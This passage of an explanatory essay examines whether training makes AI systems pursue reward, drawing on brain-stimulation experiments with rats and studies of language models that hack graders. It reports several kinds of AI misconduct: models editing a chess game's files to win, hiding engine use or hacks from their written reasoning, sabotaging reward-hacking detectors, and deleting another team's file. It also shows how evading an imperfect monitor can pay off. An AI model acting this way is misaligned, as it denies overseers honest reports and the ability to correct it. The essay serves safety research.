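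He answers the comparison with evolution by saying that evolution is slow and can test only real lives. Sperm banks haven't existed long enough to change human nature. A training algorithm with a model of the world could simulate sperm banks and correct any policy that failed to use them.

This is a good reason to expect that capable agents will watch the score, but an agent can watch the score without being willing to falsify it. Suppose no game in training lets the player edit the score. An agent that aims to win and an agent that aims for a high number on the screen then earn the same reward, so training on that reward won't favor either one. Simulated situations could separate them, but only if some include tampering and count the falsified score as a success.

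Turner and Cohen both accept that AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that plans to maximize reward, would seize control of its reward. They disagree about whether training turns a network that nobody designed as a reward-maximizing planner into something like one.

### Rats that stimulated their own brains

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University, put electrodes in rats' brains and gave the rats a lever that switched on a weak current. When the electrode was in certain regions, the rats pressed the lever repeatedly, and they soon stopped when it no longer delivered current. In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave rats a daily session with two levers, one for food and one for stimulation. Some of the rats spent so much of the session on stimulation that they ate too little to stay alive.

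These rats are the usual animal example of a learner that takes control of its own reward. They got the reward signal without the food, water or warmth that normally produces it, and their health suffered.

But the experimenters implanted the electrode and connected it to a lever, and the rats learned what the lever did by pressing it, not by working out where their rewards came from. Thorndike's Law of Effect is enough to explain why they pressed it again. Turner's account predicts the same thing, so he advises keeping the reward button away from an AI system until it can foresee what pressing would do. A precedent for Cohen's argument would be a rat that had never felt the current but understood what the lever would do and went to press it. People can understand what the electrode would do without having felt the current, and most of them don't want one.

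It is also unclear what the current gave the rats. They often needed a free pulse before they would start pressing again, while hungry rats working for food usually need no such prompt. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has argued that stimulation of this kind can create an urge without much pleasure. If so, the current may have produced the urge as well as satisfying it.

### Language models that exploit their graders

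Reward hacking is when a system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, in which optimizing an imperfect stand-in for the true reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. The definition compares two reward functions and doesn't mention motives, so a system can hack its reward without aiming for reward.

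Much of the evidence from language models is about behavior in this sense. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, told models to beat Stockfish, a chess engine too strong for them. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 hacked the game's software in 88 percent of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board. The older o1-preview tried to do so in 36 percent of 123 runs. Because the models were told to win and received no training or reward in the experiment, their behavior fits the aim of winning at least as well as the aim of getting reward.

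A small change in the instructions can remove such behavior. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told GPT-6 Astra that the test measured its ability to play chess, and left a chess engine within its reach. The model used the engine in all 20 runs, winning 19 and drawing one, and never disclosed this in its final output. Hoang then defined "your own ability" as what the model could work out by its own thinking. In five more runs with this definition, the model didn't use the engine, and lost. It may have misunderstood the original instructions, but a model aiming for a good grade might also change its behavior after reading more precise instructions about what the grader wanted.

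Hacking rates now differ widely between models. The security firm Gray Swan ran each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, repeating each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a hacking rate of 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Developers can evidently make hacking rare, but a low rate could mean either that the model aims to do honest work or that it has learned which actions graders penalize.

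Other studies change one condition at a time. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) counts an answer as a hack if it earns reward only while a loophole is open. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on mathematics problems with the answers planted in the prompt. The model learned to copy the answers and failed when the researchers removed or replaced them. The simplest description of what it learned is "copy the hint," and the hint is something that accompanied reward, as we would expect from Turner's argument.

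*U-Space* (2026) examined the internal activity of three models using 100 pairs of responses. In each pair, both responses were to the same task, but one did the task and the other gamed the stated scoring rule. The gaming responses used 33 methods, including padded lists, invented citations and remarks addressed to the judge. The researchers built a readout of the models' internal activity that could tell gaming responses from honest ones, even for methods they had left out when building it. The models therefore represent something that different ways of gaming have in common. This doesn't show that they pursue reward, because a model could use such a representation to avoid cheating.

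The pairs came from a 2025 collection by Mia Taylor and colleagues. They had trained models to imitate the gaming responses in it. In new situations, those models tended to prefer graders who knew less, and when writing their own reward function, they wrote one that gave high rewards. This is closer to pursuing reward than copying a hint is. But the models learned it by imitating examples of gaming, so the result doesn't show that training by reward would produce the same aim.

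### What hacking leads to

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of what else a model learns when training by reward leads it to hack. They gave a model information about how to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reward on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that were vulnerable to those cheats. One cheat was to end the program early with an exit code that the grader counted as success.

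The model learned to cheat, and it also behaved worse in situations unrelated to passing tests. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of cases. Ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts improved its behavior in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

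Sabotaging a detector could help a model keep collecting reward by cheating, but helping a malicious stranger brings it no reward, so reward maximization alone doesn't explain the whole pattern well. A better explanation is that the model learned something like "I am the kind of system that cheats" and behaved accordingly in other situations.

The researchers tested this by stating in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated almost every time, but the spread to other misbehavior fell by 75 to 90 percent, even though the reward and the cheating were nearly the same in both versions. What a model learns from a reward therefore depends on how it understands the rewarded action, not just on the reward's value.

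The reasoning a model writes out before it answers may not reveal its aims. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes a test in which researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models chose those answers more than 99 percent of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint in less than 2 percent of cases.

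*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name, gives an example of how training can cause such silence. As Cheng (2026) quotes it in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Google analyzed a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the reward also depended on the written reasoning. Features of solutions associated with hacking rose by 26 percent, while words related to hacking fell by 61 percent. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end. In a comparable run in which the reward didn't depend on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

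When a model stops mentioning its hacks during training, the update rule offers a simpler explanation than the model learning to hide its intentions. If answers that mention a hack score lower than answers that contain an unmentioned one, each update makes the mention less likely, whether or not the model aims to conceal anything. In either case, training has made the reasoning less informative about the model's goals.

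A model that writes "to get a higher reward, I should do this" may be using "reward" as shorthand for doing well, or repeating what it has read about AI systems. A model altering the reward mechanism itself would be more direct evidence. In 2024 Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that invited increasingly serious cheating, then gave it a chance to edit the code that computed its reward. The model edited that code in well under 1 percent of about 33,000 trials. A model can therefore come to pursue reward itself, but in that experiment it rarely did, even after training that encouraged it.

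### Do language models have goals at all?

Sutton's objection to language models is nearly the opposite of the worry about reward hacking. He told Patel in 2025 that predicting text isn't a real goal, and that without a goal there is no right thing to say, so the system has no standard for learning from the results of what it says.

A few months earlier, Silver and Sutton had proposed an alternative in their essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience." They expected learning from human text to run into limits, and wanted agents to learn mainly from long streams of their own experience. Rewards would come from measurable effects in the world instead of a person's opinion of an answer, because a human judge may not recognize an idea better than their own. A health assistant, for example, might learn from a user's heart rate, sleep and activity. To show what experience can add, they cited AlphaProof,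 a mathematics program that started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by reinforcement learning.

Patel replied that learning from text and learning from experience are less opposed than Sutton suggests. Imitation gives a model a starting point for training by reward, and by 2025 models trained this way could solve Olympiad mathematics problems. AlphaProof also began with human examples. Sutton answered that mathematics is different from learning how the physical world works. That difference may limit what such models know, but a model trained to get proofs right does have a standard of success.

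Sutton's view is also hard to reconcile with his own 2016 definition, under which a system has a goal if an observer finds it useful to describe it that way. An observer can better predict what o3 will do in a losing chess game by assuming that it is trying to win than by asking which words usually follow which. By this definition, o3 had a goal, which came from a sentence in the prompt. Applying a stricter standard, such as the psychologists' requirement that an animal represent and want an outcome, would need evidence about the model's internal workings as well as its behavior.

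Silver and Sutton also thought that experience could make AI safer. In their proposal, users would give feedback on the results, and the system would adjust which measurements counted as reward. If people became alarmed, the system could change course before doing serious harm. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that this doesn't solve the problem of which goals the agent learns. A system that learns from users' satisfaction may find that deceiving them, or controlling what they report, earns more reward than helping them. This is the same difficulty as in Cohen's camera example, except that a person takes the place of the box.

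### From reward to catastrophe

In the Conversation article's camera example, an agent whose goal is to keep the camera seeing a 1 forever can always use more energy to protect it, for instance from asteroids or people who might interfere. The agent would therefore compete with humanity for all usable energy, and if it were capable enough to win, people would have none left to live on.

The weakest step comes before any of this, in the move from "we trained it with reward" to "it plans to secure the reward signal forever." That conclusion is true by construction for an agent designed to predict reward and maximize it over an unlimited future, but for a network trained by policy gradient it is a guess about what the network will do in situations unlike its training. It is also a guess that the network would plan for the distant future, since a language model that gets a score for each answer,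 with no later score depending on it, gets no direct training in protecting future rewards. Cohen himself suggests that agents that maximize reward only over the next hour or so would be safer, though he warns that such an agent might try to break the clock that ends the hour.

Other arguments about risk don't depend on whether the trained system pursues reward. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, considers an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and a penalty if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose the agent earns 10 for success and succeeds half the time when it obeys the rule, for an average of 5. When it breaks the rule, it always succeeds, and the monitor catches one violation in five. With a penalty of 15, breaking the rule earns an average of 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 7, so training favors it. A penalty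 of 30 lowers that average to 4, so training favors obeying the rule. But if the agent gets better at evading the monitor and is caught only one time in ten, the average rises back to 7, and training favors breaking the rule again.

In this calculation, reward can be only a training signal. Each violation that increases reward becomes more likely, just as picking up cans did. Baum goes further, arguing that such training can favor treating safety rules as obstacles to get around. Whether it does depends on how the behavior generalizes, because the agent might instead learn a few shortcuts that work only in its training tasks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a given trait more common. Researchers could use such measurements in place of some of these guesses.

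A system that didn't care about reward wouldn't necessarily be safe either. Turner's trash robot doesn't want to press its own button, but his colleague Quintin Pope pointed out that it might still want to control the button so that no one else could use it to change the robot's values.
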